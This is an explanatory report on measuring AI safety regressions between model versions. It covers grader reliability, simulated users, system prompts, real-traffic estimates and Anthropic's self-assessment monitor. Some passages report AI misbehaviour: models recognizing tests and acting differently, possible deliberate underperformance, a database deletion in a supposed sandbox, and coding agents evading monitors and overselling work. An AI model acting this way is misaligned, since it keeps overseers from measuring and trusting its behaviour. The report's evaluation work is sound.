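| Two physicians (Jamil and Schmitt) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grader and physicians (Jamil and Schmitt) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Grader and reviewer (Giovanny and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Human annotators (*DisaBench*) | 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.56 |

Agreement is lower on severity in three of the four rows. In the medication test, the first column covers whole conversations and the second covers the three grades of single replies. The grader has a lower kappa for conversations because one error among three replies can change the verdict. Giovanny and colleagues' figures may be too high, since a single expert corrected existing labels instead of labeling from scratch. All 16 corrections concerned severity.

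Some of the difference is arithmetic. When evaluators merge several failing grades into one, disagreements among those grades no longer count, so raw agreement stays the same or rises.

In the medication test, the middle grade was the hardest to assign, as the middle grades were for Gupta and colleagues. "Leaky" answers, which reveal relevant information without recommending a treatment, were involved in 69 of the physicians' 94 disagreements. The grader's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.58 for leaky answers, compared with 0.98 for safe and 0.95 for unsafe ones. Giovanny and colleagues used a five-level scale and had difficulty with the boundary between grades 2 and 3 and with the second most severe grade, which was assigned too often in automatic labeling.

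Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found a different pattern. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. They graded each aspect as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm, or marked it not relevant. The most common disagreement, both among the clinicians and between the clinicians and GPT-4o as the grader, was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two ends of the scale. This may be because failing to ask a necessary question counts as highly harmful under the rubric, so two raters who disagree about whether the chatbot asked clearly enough can give grades at opposite ends.

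Overall agreement in that study was good. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus. The comparison with the consensus somewhat favors GPT-4o, because a consensus is less noisy than one person's ratings. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. But the four graders they tried gave the most harmful grade in only 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians' consensus did.

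A grader can also agree well with human reviewers on the main verdict but never use another label. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed a model for inappropriate emergency care. A panel of three graders agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the model gave in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96 over 95 conversations. But the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the clinicians applied to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

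Judging how much danger the user is in also appears harder than judging the reply. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared a grader with clinicians on 151 mental health conversations. Clinicians agreed on the severity of the user's risk 75% of the time, and the grader matched their consensus 83% of the time. For the chatbot's clinical judgment, the figures were 98% and 100%. But models pass almost all of the clinical-judgment items, so high raw agreement on them is weak evidence that the grader would notice a failure.

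These errors are particularly damaging when evaluators count severe failures. In the earlier example, version A had four severe failures and version B had one, in 200 conversations each. If a grader catches 80% of severe failures and wrongly grades 1% of all other conversations as severe, it will report about 5.2 severe failures for A and 2.8 for B on average. The fourfold difference shrinks to less than twofold, and most of the severe failures reported for B aren't severe.

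### When the grader changes between releases

Changing the grader can change the scores even when the conversations and the rubric stay the same. In *CompanionSafe*, three graders produced failure rates of 13.7%, 16.1% and 18.7% on the same 390 dialogues, while human annotators found 17.3%. In *IatroBench*, replacing Gemini 3 Flash as the grader raised the average harm score by 0.50 points when the new grader was a Claude Opus model and by 0.31 when it was GPT-5.2. Switching from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro changed the average by less than 0.01.

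Evaluators may not be able to restore the old standard by rewriting the rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested graders in five languages and found that they mostly applied their own safety standards, even when instructed to apply a different policy.

Re-grading both versions with one grader solves most of this problem. The developer can use the old version's saved transcripts instead of generating new conversations. Repeated grading adds little noise. Bentley and colleagues found alphas of 0.92 to 0.98 when the same grader rated the same conversations five times. But re-grading can't remove the effect of a new simulated user, because the old transcripts contain the old user's messages. It also can't correct for a grader that makes more mistakes on one version's style than on the other's.

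### Graders from the same family

A model that grades its own answers or those of a related model may favor answers that resemble its own. Anthropic advises against such grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found that graders favor models from their own family even when they follow a rubric.

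The evidence from safety conversations is less clear. In *CompanionSafe*, Gemini 3.8 Flash found failures in 1.6% of its own dialogues, while human annotators found them in 4.7%. The difference is about four dialogues (two versus six), which is too few to establish favoritism. Gemini may simply be a lenient grader, since it also found fewer failures than the annotators did in GPT-4o mini's dialogues (36.7% versus 44.2%).

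*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* mostly used Claude models as simulated users and graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the best score. The researchers then retested that model with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score for concerning behavior, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still below the next-best model's 3.0 in the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first place therefore probably doesn't depend on bias toward Claude models. But the GPT-5 simulated user may have caused some of the increase, so the experiment can't show how much the Claude grader favored Claude Sonnet 4.5.

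Re-grading both versions with a related grader works if the grader favors them equally, because equal errors don't create a difference. When both versions come from the grader's own developer, much of the bias may cancel out, but it won't if the new version resembles the grader more closely than the old one does. A grader from another company is a better check, and evaluators can also combine several graders. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child safety test with single prompts, used a panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If graders from different companies disagree about which version is worse, experts need to read the transcripts.

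### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth, but experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 single answers to mental health prompts on eight factors. They used a shared rubric, but the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely, was only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales.

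Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists differed because of their priorities, not carelessness. One put safety first, another valued keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Averaging their ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. The higher agreement in Bentley and colleagues' study suggests that training and questions about specific behaviors can improve agreement, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much.

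Graders sometimes disagree only about how strict to be. In *DisaBench*, four annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. If experts differ only in strictness, applying one person's standard to both versions will usually give the right direction of change, though the size of the change may depend on whose standard is used.

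Re-grading can't settle a disagreement about which behavior is better. Suppose a new version gives crisis numbers less often and asks more questions about what happened. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might call this a regression, while one who values engagement might call it an improvement. Using one grader would apply a single view consistently to both versions, but wouldn't make that view correct. Evaluators can calculate the change separately under each expert's ratings. If the new version is worse under all of them, it is a regression whichever expert is right. If the direction of the change differs between experts, the developer has to choose a standard and explain the choice.

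## Whether results from simulated conversations carry over to real use

Even with accurate graders and a narrow margin of error, a multi-turn test measures only how a model responds to simulated users in chosen scenarios. To estimate how a regression would affect a product's users, a developer also needs to know how often those scenarios arise, how real users behave in them, and what the product's other safeguards catch.

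### Why a failure rate is not a rate of harm

Evaluators choose hard scenarios because a test that every model passes can't show where to improve. OpenAI selected examples likely to provoke bad answers for the mental health tests in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models, its auditing agent generated thousands of long interactions in unusual environments. Such tests measure the failure rate under conditions that most users never create.

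Suppose a new version's failure rate in one category rises from 10% to 15%, and people have 10 million conversations a week with the product. The number of additional failures depends on how common the situation is:

| Frequency of the situation | Such conversations per week | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
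| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that every real conversation of this kind is as hard as the ones in the test. If only one in ten is that hard, and the two versions do equally well in the rest, the 5,000 extra failures become 500. If a filter then blocks 80% of the bad answers, 100 reach a user. Some of those users will ignore the answer or already know what it contains. In the bottom row, one failure every two weeks could still matter more than thousands of mild ones if it gives someone usable instructions for a weapon.

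### Simulated users compared with people

Researchers have only recently begun to check simulated users against real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of their behavior as scarce.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the user on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail customer service. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents under test succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback. More capable models didn't reliably make more realistic users, so a developer can't assume that simulating the user with a more capable model brings a test closer to real use.

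The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes two studies with similar results. Naous and colleagues trained models on real conversations to play the user, and assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users imitated some demographic and dialect groups better than others. Tests with simulated users could therefore miss a regression that mainly affects people who write in a particular dialect.

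*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It collected 909 conversations in which people used language models for math tutoring or writing documents, then tested how closely simulated users matched the people's messages and their ratings of the assistants. The best simulated users, which had profiles of a person's background and writing style, reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.7 means that simulated users and people would disagree on the order of about one pair in four. Disagreement is most likely when the two ratings in a pair are close, as they usually are for successive versions of a model.

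All these studies measured how well assistants helped with legitimate tasks, so it isn't clear which way the error would go in a safety test. A simulated user in crisis who describes feelings clearly and accepts the first helpline number would make a model look safer than it is with people who are angry or evasive. A simulated user who keeps pushing for ten messages, when most people would give up after two, would make it look less safe. Failure rates in *CompanionSafe* more than tripled with a different simulated user, which suggests that such errors can be large.

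The error matters less for a comparison if it is the same for both versions, but versions can differ in which users they handle well. Suppose the old version fails with 20% of persistent users and 2% of others, while the new version fails with 12% and 5%. In a test where half the users are persistent, the failure rate falls from 11% to 8.5%. In real use, where perhaps one user in ten is persistent, it rises from 3.8% to 5.7%, so the test would show an improvement even though most users would get a worse model.

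To detect this problem, evaluators need to compare the overall mix of real and simulated behavior, not just check whether each simulated user seems realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups behaviors into clusters and compares how real and simulated users are distributed across them. A developer could use such data to weight each kind of simulated user by its share of real traffic.

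Another check is to repeat the comparison with several simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on conversations with simulated users and then had people compare the assistants. Testing the assistants with simulated users they hadn't trained with could approximate how well the training carried over to people. A developer who trains and tests a model with the same simulated user may be measuring how well the model has adapted to that user.

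### The model and the product around it

The clearest measured gap between a model and a product is in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of conversations without a system prompt and in 94% (± 7%) with the claude.ai system prompt. This 34-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points and would remain significant even if clustering doubled that margin. It is also much larger than the difference between any two model versions in this category.

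Some instructions in the system prompt target specific weaknesses. One steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says so first. Another tells it not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. Anthropic added the first instruction before launch to address behavior its experts observed. If they observed it in the same scenarios that produced the 94% score, that score may overstate how much the prompt helps in new situations.

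A developer can't use this gap to adjust scores in other categories, because the same prompt made little difference on election integrity. Including the prompt can also change the direction of a comparison between models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the self-harm score rose slightly without the prompt and fell with it, although neither change is significant.

The 60% figure is most useful to companies that build their own products on the model, because they can use it to estimate how much protection their own instructions would have to add. It also helps Anthropic decide what to change in training. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that it was also working to fix such weaknesses in training for future releases. The 94% figure better indicates whether the model is ready for claude.ai.

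Neither score includes the filters that Anthropic applies in production. In some cases, a filter sends a risky request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. The safety of those answers depends partly on Opus 4.8, which the new scores don't measure, so a release decision for the finished product also needs a test with the filters and fallback switched on.

### What changed in ChatGPT's traffic

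In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates from real use for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It had developed the update with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the area, compared with the August version.

It also ran automated tests of more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area, so the improvement on tests can be compared with the improvement in traffic:

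| Area | Acceptable on the test, before and after | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests showed the right direction in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. One likely reason is that OpenAI built these tests, which it calls "Production Benchmarks," around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Such tests contain many of the old version's typical failures but few of the new version's, so they tend to exaggerate progress.

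Clinicians also rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They didn't compare the new model with the August version, so their figures can't be used to confirm or contradict the other figures. They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI gives the traffic results only as relative reductions. A 65% fall could mean that failures dropped from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It does estimate that, among users active in a given week, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% have conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on rare events.

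For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to both the new model and additional safeguards, so the model may not account for all of it. Business Standard reports that Anthropic advises developers to distinguish observational tests, which describe behavior, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular change caused it. OpenAI's comparison of traffic before and after the update is observational.

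The same update shows why traffic data from some areas can't confirm or rule out a small regression in another. Of the 13 categories in the addendum's main safety table, only extremism got worse, from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI published no margin of error for this change, and its traffic estimates cover only mental health and emotional reliance.

Developers can also learn what to test from real use. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes been less reliable in long interactions than in short ones. It then built a test of long, hard conversations based on real situations, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable.

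In later work on risks that become clear only over several messages, OpenAI also compared responses in everyday chats with and without "safety summaries," a feature intended to help ChatGPT recognize such risks. The responses were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference. This is evidence that the feature did not make ordinary conversations worse, but a sample of everyday chats would contain too few dangerous ones to measure its benefit.

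### Priority grades in Anthropic's monitor

In October 2026, Anthropic described a different way of studying real traffic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude assesses each monitored conversation immediately after responding. It can record the type of harm, a priority level and whether it refused the request. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. Anthropic has run the system on a large part of its traffic since June.

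On Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. It caught 94% of high-priority conversations, and its false-positive rate was 1%.

The monitor therefore misses more than one in five flagged conversations overall, but only about one in seventeen of those that matter most. How reassuring this is depends on how many conversations count as high priority, as two invented cases show:

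| Of 1,000 flagged conversations | High priority caught | Lower priority caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are high priority | 94 of 100 | 686 of 900 (76%) | 780 |
| 500 are high priority | 470 of 500 | 310 of 500 (62%) | 780 |

Both cases fit the published percentages. If each high-priority conversation counted as ten others, the monitor's score would be 86% in the first case and 91% in the second. Anthropic could also raise the 94% without improving the monitor, by reserving "high priority" for the most blatant conversations. The definition, like severity thresholds in a test, needs to stay fixed for releases to be comparable.

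These priority levels describe the conversation, and Claude may have refused every request in it. To estimate how often a new version does harm, Anthropic would have to grade the severity of the model's answers in the flagged conversations where it helped.

The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes too. If that classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and no harmless ones, the monitor's true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20% of harmful conversations the monitor catches.

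As with graders, a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. OpenAI makes this point about its own detection systems, comparing them to medical tests for a rare disease. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of the monitor's flags would be correct, so a developer who counted flags without reviewing them would mostly be counting false alarms.

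Claude assesses its own conversations, so a new version changes both the model and the monitor. If the new version fails to recognize a harmful purpose, it may help the user and also leave the conversation unflagged. The number of flags would then fall even though the model had become less safe. To compare versions, Anthropic would need to apply the same separate classifier to a random sample of conversations from each version, including unflagged ones.

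A few users can also dominate the counts. ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site, reports that in August the monitor flagged more than 100,000 cases of material related to child abuse from a single customer. If that customer left, the total could fall sharply without any change in the model. Results also cluster in a test with ten conversations per scenario, but on a much smaller scale.

The monitor did much worse against people who were trying to get past it. ABP Live reports that attackers succeeded in 54% of cases in an internal cybersecurity test with no other safeguard active. Average traffic contains few skilled attackers, so hard tests remain necessary.

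### When a model recognizes the test

A simulated conversation can also mislead evaluators if the tested model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models did this in some scenarios, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic added that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect.

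The main problem in comparing versions is that one may recognize tests more often than the other. Suppose both versions behave acceptably in 98% of the conversations they recognize as tests and 88% of the others. If the old version recognizes 20% of the test conversations, it scores 90%. If the new version recognizes 60%, it scores 94%, although it is no safer with real users. Even if the new version's rate in unrecognized conversations fell to 78%, it would still score 90%, and the ten-point drop would not show in the overall score.

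Newer models may recognize tests more often because they are more capable or because their training data includes descriptions of similar tests. Keeping the simulated user fixed makes comparisons fairer in other respects, but it may give newer models more chances to learn that user's patterns.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also lower its score. A model that believes the situation isn't real may take an action it would otherwise refuse, as GPT-5 arguably did when it deleted a customer database in a supposed sandbox. Anthropic also considers it possible that a model would deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, for instance to improve its chances of release. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed number of points.

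The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This misses cases where a model detects the test but doesn't write about it. The count may also become less informative as models gain control over what they write. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

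For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measured the model's unstated awareness of being tested and tried suppressing the internal representations associated with it. If a model behaves worse after this, its ordinary score probably depended partly on recognizing the test. But the intervention may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so a worse result isn't conclusive.

Developers can address test recognition more directly by making scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its simulated audits more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. After such a change, a developer comparing two versions of a model has to retest the old one, because its earlier score comes from a test that was easier to recognize. Discarding the conversations in which a model mentions being tested is not a good substitute, because if the two versions recognize the test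 in different scenarios, the remaining conversations will differ in difficulty.

### What traffic data can't show

Real conversations avoid the problem of artificial users, but they rarely allow a fair comparison between models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for cases where AI coding agents gave a false impression of success. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of real sessions and severe overselling of the agent's work in 1.8%. But each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the study warns against comparing the models' rates. For example, people may give a newer model harder tasks, so it could fail more often without being worse.

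A developer could solve this by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during a gradual release. Detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 15% would require 683 relevant conversations per version. If the situation arises in one conversation in 10,000, that means about 6.8 million conversations per version. If failures in real use were rarer and rose from 1% to 1.5%, the test would need about 77 million per version. Large products could reach these numbers, but the test would expose real users to the possible regression.

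Real traffic cannot replace tests for the rarest and most severe harms. A product may have had no conversations in which someone came close to building a weapon, but that is little evidence of what the model would do in one. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled blocking had also disabled logging, so the absence of alerts gave no information about how people were using the models.

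Conversation logs also don't show what users do afterward. Someone with harmful aims may collect harmless-looking pieces from several services and combine them elsewhere, as the security testers did with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. When a conversation ends after the model suggests a crisis line, the person may have called it, given up or opened another chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with users or link conversations to outside records, and both would intrude on people when they most need privacy.
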